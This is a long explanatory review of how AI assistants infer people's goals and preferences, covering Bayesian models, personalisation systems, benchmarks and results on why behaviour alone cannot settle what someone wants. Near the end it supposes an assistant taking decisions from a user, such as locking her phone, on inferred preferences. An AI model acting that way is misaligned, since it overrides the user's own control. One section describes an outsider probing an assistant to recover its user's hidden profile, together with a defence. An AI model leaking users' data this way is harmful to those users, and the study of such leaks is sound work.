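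The opposite mistake is less harmful. A robot that takes a teacher literally learns less than it could, but teaching still helps it. Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same reward. From best to worst, with ties possible, the four combinations are:

1. a teacher with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a person who isn't teaching with a literal robot
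4. a person who isn't teaching with a robot that expects teaching

In the proof, each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching, by definition, does not make things worse for a literal robot.

Another test used data from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score points, while others knew that a learner was watching and that they would share in its score. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as well as the robot that assumed teaching, even when people were trying to teach. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. Simulations suggested that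 this mixture could explain only part of the result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

The robot's inferences did not improve when it assumed a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour, although that model predicted people's actions much better. Inference with Bayes' rule depends on how people's actions would differ under different goals, and a model can predict actions well overall while getting those differences wrong.

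*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. But that control can lead to more mistakes. In the two-shape example, suppose 20% of people want shape A and 80% want shape B. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects signals is right every time if everyone signals. If no one does, half of those who want B put their block at the side and get A, so the robot is right only 60% of the time. It does better overall only if more than half of people signal. Even if fewer do, people who want A might prefer it, because the literal robot never builds A.

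An assistant could learn how each person communicates instead of making the same assumption about everyone. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated speakers who give instructions for stacking blocks. Both sometimes leave out a colour or a number. One does so only when the missing detail matches the previous stack. The other is careless, and the missing detail matches the previous stack in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

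A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question deducts 5. Someone who guesses correctly with probability p can expect 20p − 10 points, while asking guarantees 5 if the answer makes the correct structure clear, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. Guessing earns 10 points on average with the first speaker and −3.3 with the second, so the best strategy is never to question the first speaker and always to question the second about incomplete instructions.

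Like people in an earlier study, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave lower confidence ratings when the careless speaker left something out. But they didn't use this difference in confidence to decide when to ask questions. They either asked too often regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked. A designer could try applying the 0.75 rule in a separate program, using the model's record of correct guesses with each speaker.

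## From one goal to a person's lasting preferences

If you ask a friend whether she wants tea or coffee, you learn what to make tonight, but her answer is only weak evidence of a lasting preference. An assistant that knew her lasting preference wouldn't need to ask again tomorrow.

### Taste, circumstance and habit

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) describes Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If no other box had a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the eggplant. If every box had one, she more likely wanted the sandwich.

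Their model assumes that Alice adds up the value of everything in a box and is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose there are three boxes, anything she likes adds 2 to a box's value, and she is equally likely to like eggplant, to like cookies, or to have no favourite. The table gives the probability of each possibility after she picks the eggplant box.

| What Alice likes | Only her box has a cookie | Every box has a cookie |
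|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Cookies | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Jern and colleagues also asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, such as candy X. The strongest evidence was choosing one piece of X over one piece of any of four other candies. Choosing X plus three other candies over a single different one was weak evidence, since almost anyone would rather have four candies than one. The model's predictions agreed with these rankings.

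Habit is harder to separate from taste, because both make people repeat their choices. In Gershman and colleagues' commuting experiment, participants were told that the agent had ignored a new shortcut and were asked to explain why. They cited habit or routine in 43% of explanations after seeing two earlier trips and 57% after seeing eight. A change of circumstances can help tell habit and taste apart. If someone always buys the cheapest coffee and switches as soon as the prices are equal, she was probably responding to the price.

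People can also choose something by mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, and reports that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

### How other people's choices narrow the guess

Knowing what most people like can help when one person's choices are ambiguous. If the priors for Alice were 0.1 for eggplant, 0.6 for cookies and 0.3 for neither, the 0.41 for eggplant in the table would fall to 0.12.

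Hierarchical inference learns these priors from other people. It works at two levels, estimating how tastes vary across a population and where one person falls within it:

P(θ | choices, population) ∝ P(choices | θ) × P(θ | population)

Here θ stands for one person's preferences. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) gives an early version in which several experts do the same task with different preferences.

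The spread of tastes matters as well as the average. In two hypothetical towns, people choose tea half the time overall. In the divided town, half the residents choose tea 90% of the time and the other half 10%. In the other town, where tastes are similar, half choose it 60% of the time and the other half 40%. The table shows the probability that a newcomer's next drink will be tea.

| Town | Before any choice | After one tea | After two teas |
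|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Similar | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

One cup is almost enough to infer a resident's lasting preference in the divided town, but even two cups hardly change the guess in the other town, where residents choose mostly by mood or circumstance.

A population can also show which characteristics go together. Frolichs, Rosenblau and Korn (2022) tested whether people use this knowledge when they learn about a stranger's personality, in *Incorporating social knowledge structures into computational models*. In their first experiment, 35 participants guessed how each of four strangers had rated themselves on 60 traits and saw the real rating after each guess. The model that fit best started from the average person and spread each correction to related traits. For example, suppose a participant rates a stranger's politeness 3 points too low. With a learning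 rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 between politeness and friendliness, the estimate of friendliness rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.9 points.

This is good evidence that people combine both kinds of knowledge, although most first meetings provide far less than 60 rounds of feedback. The study was about traits, but the same researchers had earlier found that people combine knowledge in a similar way when learning about preferences. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, also found that learners seemed to benefit from knowing which preferences were popular.

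Even so, people predict each other's choices only modestly well. Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, showed participants another person's choices between pairs of invented films, then asked what that person had chosen from a new set. Participants were right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A statistical model given the same choices was right 59% of the time. In a separate experiment, where the choices came from a program with fixed tastes, participants were right 77% of the time. Real people are much less consistent than the program, which limits how well any observer can predict their choices.

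### A learned encoder of users

Hierarchical inference can be amortised, like goal inference, by training a network on many users in advance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, do this with a system called LatentPersonal. Its encoder reads a few of a user's interactions and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that represents the user's preferences. These numbers then adjust a language model:

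ΔW = B × diag(z) × A

ΔW is the change to one of the model's weight matrices. Every user has the same A and B, and each number in z scales one of the adjustments that A and B define. A new user therefore needs a new z but no further training.

During training, the encoder sees some of each user's interactions, and the adjusted model has to predict the user's preferred responses in the others. Training minimises

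prediction error + w × KL(q(z | interactions) ‖ N(0, I))

The second term measures how far the user's distribution, q, departs from a bell curve shared by the whole population, and w sets how much the term counts. A number in z adds nothing to this distance if it has the population's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, but adds about 2.3 if its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.5. The encoder therefore learns to treat someone as unusual only when this improves its predictions enough.

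The population term seems to matter a great deal. On HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, removing it lowered the personalisation score after one interaction from 5.95 to 4.57. The system also did better with a user's own z than with another user's z or the population average, so it had learned more than a generally popular style.

The next table compares results on PRISM, which contains real people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the responses, and PersonaMem, which uses constructed personas. Scores measure how well the content suits the user, and all methods use the same 8-billion-parameter model.

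| Method | PRISM, 1 interaction | PRISM, 8 | PersonaMem, 1 | PersonaMem, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 4.18 | 4.18 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 5.84 | 4.87 | 6.39 |
| Separate training for each user | 4.05 | 5.23 | 5.97 | 6.40 |
| LatentPersonal | 4.28 | 5.79 | 6.14 | 6.42 |

With real people, one interaction raised LatentPersonal's score by only 0.10, compared with 1.13 for the personas. After eight interactions with real people, putting the examples in the prompt did slightly better than LatentPersonal. But on HiCUPID, the encoder adapted to a user in 0.02 seconds after one interaction, while separate training took 0.37 seconds.

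### One written hypothesis, checked against the record

A designer can also store a user's preferences as a sentence. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes PREFINE, which does this for assistants that use tools such as booking services. If a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, PREFINE may infer that she prefers affordable options and book an economy seat, even though she has never booked a flight.

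After each session, a language model proposes a revised hypothesis. A verifier then checks whether the user's whole history supports it, whether it is general enough to reuse, whether the assistant could act on it, and whether it fits how she has behaved over time. If the hypothesis fails, the verifier gives feedback and the model tries again, up to five times. Unlike people playing Block Words, PREFINE keeps only one hypothesis, though it can include several preferences.

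Yoon and colleagues tested it on 4,695 requests with missing details and 459 user histories. The table gives average F1 scores for five language models when the current conversation contained no clues. F1 penalises both missing and wrong details and has a maximum of 100. The columns show how often the right value had appeared in the user's history.

| Method | Several times | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
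| Whole history in the prompt | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

The existing memory systems Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM did worse than the raw history when the value had never appeared, since a record of past choices doesn't contain that value. PREFINE scored 32.3, which is nearly double the raw history's score but still low.

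The improvement came from checking. In tests with three of the models, five rounds of revision scored 13.4 without a verifier and 57.9 with one. PREFINE used about 8,900 tokens to update its memory after each session, but the finished hypothesis added only 26 tokens to a later request.

Yoon and colleagues assembled these users' histories from existing collections of dialogue rather than following real individuals over time, and ensured that choices supporting the target preference outnumbered those against it. There were only five preferences, such as low cost and saving energy, and each stayed the same throughout, whereas real histories are likely to be messier.

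### Predicting real decisions

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, used records from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They selected 2,000 accounts and asked language models to predict which outcome an account would finally back in a market (141,445 examples in the full dataset) and whether its next trade would be to buy or sell (nearly 1.5 million examples). The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy with different kinds of history. The first row is a single baseline for all the models in the study.

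| Information about the account | Final position | Next trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Its recent history | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| A written profile | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Examples from other accounts | 71.0% | 68.9% |

Real behaviour therefore helps predict what someone will do next. A profile worked best for predicting final positions, while recent history worked best for predicting individual trades. That makes sense if a profile captures lasting tendencies and the next trade depends more on circumstances, such as what the account already holds. Some smaller models given history did no better than the baseline, and profiles of randomly chosen accounts worked less well than relevant ones.

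The accounts are real, but an account does not necessarily represent one person. One trader may use several accounts, a group may share one, and some may be automated. A bet also shows what someone expects to happen, which may differ from what they want. BehaviorBench therefore supports the claim that past behaviour predicts future behaviour more strongly than the claim that language models can identify preferences.

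### What a history leaves out

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between details that an assistant can infer from a person's history and details it has to ask about. The benchmark's 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone and all concern one invented person, Jordan Avery, who has 3,051 recorded activities. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", the assistant can identify the restaurant from the history, but it has to ask about the time and the number of guests because even a complete history can't reveal them.

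The table shows the percentage of each that agents got right. In the last row, an extra step tells the agent to look for missing details and ask about them before starting.

| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable details | Details it must ask about | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 |
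| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, clarifying first | 82.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 53.8 |

The agents operated the apps well but often chose the wrong details. Some didn't notice that they had a choice and accepted whatever date the app had filled in. The extra step nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 5's score on details it had to ask about, but the share of its requests that obtained new and necessary information fell from 60% to 43%.

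More history didn't solve this problem. Seeing the 50 most relevant activities raised Qwen 3.8-27B's score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and seeing the full history raised it no further. With the full history, the model asked about only 21% of the details it couldn't infer, down from 34% with no history. The results come from one persona and a simulated user, so they don't show how well the agents would work with a variety of real people.

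### Inferring values from other values

Most people have never had a scorpion in their bedroom, so their behaviour gives no direct evidence of how they would feel about one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one there. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health. He argues that an AI system could do the same, because people value many things as a means to something else.

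His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much someone values the outcome o for its own sake, and Impact is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Its impact is then (0.1 × −10) − (0.3 × −10) = 2. If the injection itself has a value of −0.5 for her, being vaccinated is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An observer can also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid flu. A system that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated could not predict that she would also wash her hands more often in winter.

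People seem to reason this way. One participant in the study by Roth and Marsella inferred that their mother intended to be a good wife partly because this was important to her. De Font-Reaulx doesn't report an experiment with machines, but the test of PREFINE comes close to one, since it requires a system to use a general preference to predict an unfamiliar choice. Writing the preference down helped, although the low score suggests that this kind of inference is still hard to make reliably.

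The approach also depends on knowing why someone has a preference. A woman who eats cheaply may want to save money on everything, or she may be saving for a business-class seat. The observer also needs to know what the person believes. If Miriam thinks the vaccine doesn't work, its value to her falls to −0.5, however much she dislikes flu. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do when someone, such as a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless, wants something only because of a false belief.

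De Font-Reaulx argues that population statistics can't replace this reasoning, because many situations are too personal or too new to have precedents. That is a good objection to predicting every preference from similar users, but his confidence about Macron's cousin also relies on knowing that nearly everyone values health. Hierarchical inference can identify such basic values, and reasoning about means and ends can apply them to new situations.

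### Stereotypes, changing tastes and leaked profiles

Population priors make an assistant slower to understand people who differ from their group. Suppose 95% of a group choose tea nine times in ten, and the other 5% choose coffee just as often. A member of the group who picks coffee once has only a 32% probability of being a coffee drinker. After a second coffee, this rises to 81%. With equal priors, the probability would have been 90% after the first coffee. If the assistant serves tea without asking, it may never see the choices that would correct its assumption.

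Profiles can also go out of date. In ten of the iPrefBench tasks, Jordan has recently departed from an older pattern, for example by switching from window seats to aisle seats. Agents got the personal details right less often than usual in these tasks. Giving less weight to older choices helps. After 40 window seats followed by six aisle seats, a simple count gives the aisle 13%. If each choice counts for 20% less than the one after it, the aisle gets 74%. But the estimate then rests on the equivalent of about five choices, so a few unusual trips can distort it.

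People's preferences may even change when they learn about others. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (2016) describes a study in which over 700 young people learned how willing someone else was to wait for a reward. Their own preferences shifted, and their uncertainty about what they wanted was an important reason. An assistant that tells uncertain users what similar people chose might therefore create some of the preferences it later records.

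A user's profile can also leak through the assistant's choices. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider without access to the assistant's memory can learn about its user by making ordinary requests and, in effect, inferring the assistant's goals from its choices. For example, if the assistant repeatedly picks vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet, the user is probably vegetarian.

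Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, their method recovered hidden information with an F1 score of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method. On three commercial memory services, the scores were 0.50 and 0.18, respectively. Those tests used synthetic histories and only information that each service had definitely retained, so they don't show how much of a real user's profile would leak.

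The leak comes from the personalised choices themselves, so hiding the stored profile doesn't prevent this. The most effective defence Li and colleagues tested withheld some choices that personalisation had changed. It reduced the average recovery score to 0.19 but made the assistant less useful. A designer could limit what leaks by giving the assistant only the preferences it needs for each task, so that a caterer might learn about the user's diet but not her travel plans or finances.

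## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Suppose an assistant had a complete record of a user's actions and could predict her next one without error. It would still need a human model, meaning an account of how people's wants lead to their actions, to work out what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can show which human model is right.

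### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), so every planner and reward function that together produce it fit the evidence equally well.

For example, these three agents all make tea every evening, although coffee is just as easy to make:

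| Agent | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
| Always chooses worst | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "make tea" |

An assistant should make tea for the rational agent, coffee for the agent that always chooses its worst option, and either drink for the agent with no preferences.

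An observer can also explain any behaviour with the opposite reward. Suppose a planner p, given a reward R, produces the behaviour p(R). If −p is a planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel out.

Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no choices, so an assistant doesn't need to know the scale. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that watching the same person in several environments can narrow down the reward function. But that proof assumes the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three explanations still fit even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

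Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions. So whatever an assistant does based on behaviour alone, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that produces only the behaviour. The three explanations in the table are hardly longer than such a program. "Give 1 point for doing what she does, and choose the most points" adds about a line of code, and reversing the signs adds a little more.

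An explanation of behaviour that people would find reasonable probably takes more code than one that only reproduces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can reproduce the prices without separating taste from bias, but a reasonable account of the buyers' preferences has to include how much each contributed to each price.

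The claim that reasonable explanations are longer is a conjecture backed by informal arguments. The other half of the argument is firmer. Even if the right explanation were very short, its reversal would be about as short, so an assistant couldn't use simplicity to decide whether to make tea or coffee. The proof requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

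### How people manage it

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include judgements about what counts as rational behaviour.

*Humans interpreting humans* notes that most people agree someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. It explains this agreement by suggesting that people use similar mental machinery to interpret one another and themselves. It then explicitly assumes that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's actual preferences and rationality.

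Agreement between observers is weak evidence for that assumption, since people whose minds work the same way would also make the same mistakes. Heider and Simmel's viewers largely agreed about why the disc went into the house, even though the disc was a piece of cardboard and had no goals. Real people can say whether a guess about them was right, which is better evidence, but only for an observer who assumes that people's accounts of themselves are informative.

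Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and argues that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation observers choose for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's preference stance is instead meant to work out what to satisfy. Accurate prediction doesn't settle that, because all three tea-makers are equally predictable. He writes that a superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and "not be wrong".

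One reader objected that a person who competently seeks good outcomes might be physically simpler than one who seeks bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong answers that the first description seems simpler to people because they already have the machinery for it. But physical evidence can still help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very likely to win, but Bob is playing as if his were even better. If Alice stays in, she may want his money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. An observer who could see which information she used might be able to tell which she wants. With a real brain, the observer would first have to work out what its signals mean.

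We can probably conclude that shared assumptions are necessary, but not that they are arbitrary. For example, an assistant can assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow. Few users would object, and this assumption rules out an agent that always chooses the option it wants least. The harder cases involve less obvious assumptions, on which people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

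### Which errors in the human model matter

Any practical model of human behaviour will contain some errors. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer the right preferences. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong preferences. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error, and still identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

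The observer can also be wrong about β, the parameter that sets how reliably people choose well. If the true value is 1 and the observer assumes 2, then in the long run all the inferred rewards come out half as large, but in the same order.

Errors in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can be far worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The reason is that rewards can include something like a refundable deposit. Suppose a person values going into the kitchen at 1, and the observer assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Two reward functions then fit her behaviour equally well:

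- She gets 1 for going into the kitchen.
- She gets 901 for going in and loses 1,000 when she leaves, one step later.

With a factor of 0.9, the loss of 1,000 counts as 900, so the visit is worth 1 under both reward functions. But if the true factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and the visit is worth −9 under the second reward function. An assistant that had settled on the second function would then keep her out of the kitchen.

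No sensible designer would choose the second reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures, if the true one is still included. They found the same sensitivity to errors about how actions change the world. These errors are harder to avoid because people often misjudge what their actions will do.

They also proved that a small difference in behaviour can correspond to opposite preferences. Someone who makes tea on 50.1% of evenings may slightly prefer tea, and someone who makes it on 49.9% may slightly prefer coffee. Their measure of error ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts mistaking one preference for the other as a complete failure, although serving either person the wrong drink would do little harm.

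### When a better model helps

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also proves that an almost exactly right model of a person can still lead to a very large error when actions vary continuously, like the force on a joystick. The proof uses a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

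They then proved that under certain conditions

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model measures how far the predicted probabilities of actions are from the true ones, in the situations the person meets. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour distinguishes between rewards. Halving the error in the model also halves the bound on the error in the reward. The main condition roughly means that an action can't become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. This is often true, though Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where it isn't.

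They tested the idea in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Ten people played it, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position from the network's behaviour. The errors were larger when the researchers assumed near-optimal play, and shrank as the assumed model of the player came closer to the network's actual behaviour.

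This is encouraging, but the task was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, the pad's position, so nothing like the deposit could arise. The researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the correct answer, while a real designer may correct one bias and overlook another. Skalse and Abate also criticise the measure of error. Doubling every reward counts as a large change even though it affects no choices, and two very small reward functions can count as close even if they rank everything in opposite orders.

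The two sets of results are compatible. A better human model is more likely to help when the designer already knows the form of the reward and has only a few numbers to estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method still works, with somewhat weaker bounds, if the person is slightly mistaken about the objective or more random than the observer assumes. This guarantee does not extend to a person acting from a strong habit.

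An inferred reward function can also be useful without accurately describing what people want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. Recommending a good route doesn't require knowing whether a driver would rather not commute at all.

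### A habit read as a preference

Suppose a woman has come to prefer coffee to tea in the morning by 1 unit of utility. On 80% of mornings, though, she makes tea out of habit. On the other 20%, she makes a Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, so she chooses tea 27% of the time. Altogether, she makes tea on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 85% of mornings.

An assistant that leaves out habit can explain this only by a strong taste for tea. More mornings will make it more certain of the wrong answer. Adding habit to the model helps only if the assistant knows how strong the habit is:

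| Assumed share of habitual mornings | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| 0% | Tea, by 1.76 |
| 50% | Tea, by 0.88 |
| 70% | Almost none |
| 80% | Coffee, by 1 |

All four rows predict tea on 85% of mornings. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, but here it arises with an ordinary person. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people most often choose the action they like best, and she doesn't.

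If a woman makes tea every morning, an AI assistant can't tell from that alone whether she wants tea or is acting out of habit. The assistant could ask her, or see what she orders in a hotel room without a kettle, though this comparison assumes she wants the same thing there as at home. If the assistant instead makes her tea automatically every morning, it will strengthen the habit.

### Options the person didn't have

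An assistant can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Suppose a friend makes tea three evenings in a row. At first, the assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that she values her favourite 2 units more than the other. If both were available and β = 1, each cup of tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by e² ≈ 7.4, and after three cups the assistant is 99.8% sure. But if the coffee had run out, the three cups are no evidence of her preference, and the probability should still be 50%.

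Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) that some such errors can be catastrophic. Others do little harm. For example, if the assistant wrongly counts cold gravy among her options, its estimate hardly changes, because it already rated that choice as very unlikely.

Software assistants seem especially prone to the harmful kind of mistake. If a user renames 50 files by hand, an assistant that can use every command in the program may infer that she likes to check each one, when she has never heard of the command that renames them all. The assistant should compare her action with the options she knew about, and to do that it needs some evidence of what she has used or seen before.

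### Wanting different things at different times

People also depart from their own plans in regular ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* covers one of the best-known patterns, hyperbolic discounting, in which people give far too much weight to rewards that are very close. A common formula is:

present value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 per hour, watching another video at 11 pm is worth 4, and feeling rested at 7 am is worth 10. The table compares the two at different times.

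| Time of decision | Video | Feeling rested | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | 4/9 = 0.44 | 10/17 = 0.59 | Go to bed on time |
| 11 pm | 4/1 = 4 | 10/9 = 1.11 | Watch the video |

Suppose a woman often stays up late watching videos. An observer who sees only this, and assumes ordinary discounting, may conclude that she values videos more than sleep. If the observer also sees her set a bedtime reminder in the afternoon, hyperbolic discounting explains both actions without any change in how much she values videos or sleep. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* showed that repeated mistakes mislead an observer who treats them as random noise.

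Online platforms face this problem on a large scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to make its users better off but sees only how much they use it. In the model, users can have long sessions that they get very little from, and a series of changes can steadily raise usage until people suddenly quit. Whether higher usage makes users better or worse off depends on how the content changes. This is a mathematical model and not a measurement of real users, but it shows how a platform could keep raising usage while serving its users worse.

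### What modelling a bias recovers

An observer who knows about a person's bias can still infer a great deal about what she wants. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared inference that used the correct kind of irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption made inference much worse than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the better one.

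Irrationality sometimes even helped the observer infer a person's preferences when the observer knew what type it was. For example, occasional mistakes in choosing between two drinks show how strongly a person prefers one, whereas perfectly consistent choices show only which one she prefers.

It is hard to tell which bias a person has. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the human model from data and ran into significant practical problems. Inference is also harder when the person is still learning how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes this problem for an observer who sees only her actions as she improves.

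*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that some biases cannot be detected by observation alone. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but a customer recognises only 80% of the good meals as good, so the restaurant seems good to her 40% of the time. She will act exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant that really is good 40% of the time. An observer who sees only where she eats can do no better than chance at telling the two customers apart.

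Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what the person already believes. In their model, the surer a user is that an option is good, the more likely she is to overlook its failures, so she can get stuck with a poor option permanently. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. An observer could detect this bias by making a user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user would soon switch to another option, while a biased one would stay. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row distinguished the two fairly reliably.

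The same test can't detect the restaurant customer's bias, because she notices every bad meal. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and that assistants should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, using real evidence against those people's beliefs. Whether an observer could identify confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

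### Assumptions a designer can state openly

Since an assistant can't avoid normative assumptions, its designer can at least write them down, where users can dispute them. The results above suggest several candidates:

| Assumption | What it rules out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People get what they want more often than chance would allow | Agents that always choose worst | Tasks beyond their skill, such as Lunar Lander |
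| Other people's reading of a person is informative | Explanations no human would find plausible | Unfamiliar cultures and situations |
| People choose among the options they know about | Treating ignorance as taste | Options they know about but forgot |
| Repetition in one setting may be habit | Treating every routine as a preference | Routines people have chosen and value |
| Considered plans count for more than momentary choices | Treating every late night as a preference | Plans made to please someone else |

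The last row is the most contested. A model of hyperbolic discounting can show that a woman wants one thing at 3 pm and another at 11 pm, but not which of the two an assistant should serve. Someone who stays up past her planned bedtime to finish a wonderful film may be glad the next day that she did.

The designer also has to decide what the assistant may do once it has inferred what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that maximises a person's inferred reward and models her as irrational has an incentive to take decisions away from her. If it correctly infers that she wants to sleep, it could lock her phone at 11 pm. She might be grateful if she had asked for that in the afternoon, but modelling her bias correctly doesn't give the assistant permission to do it.
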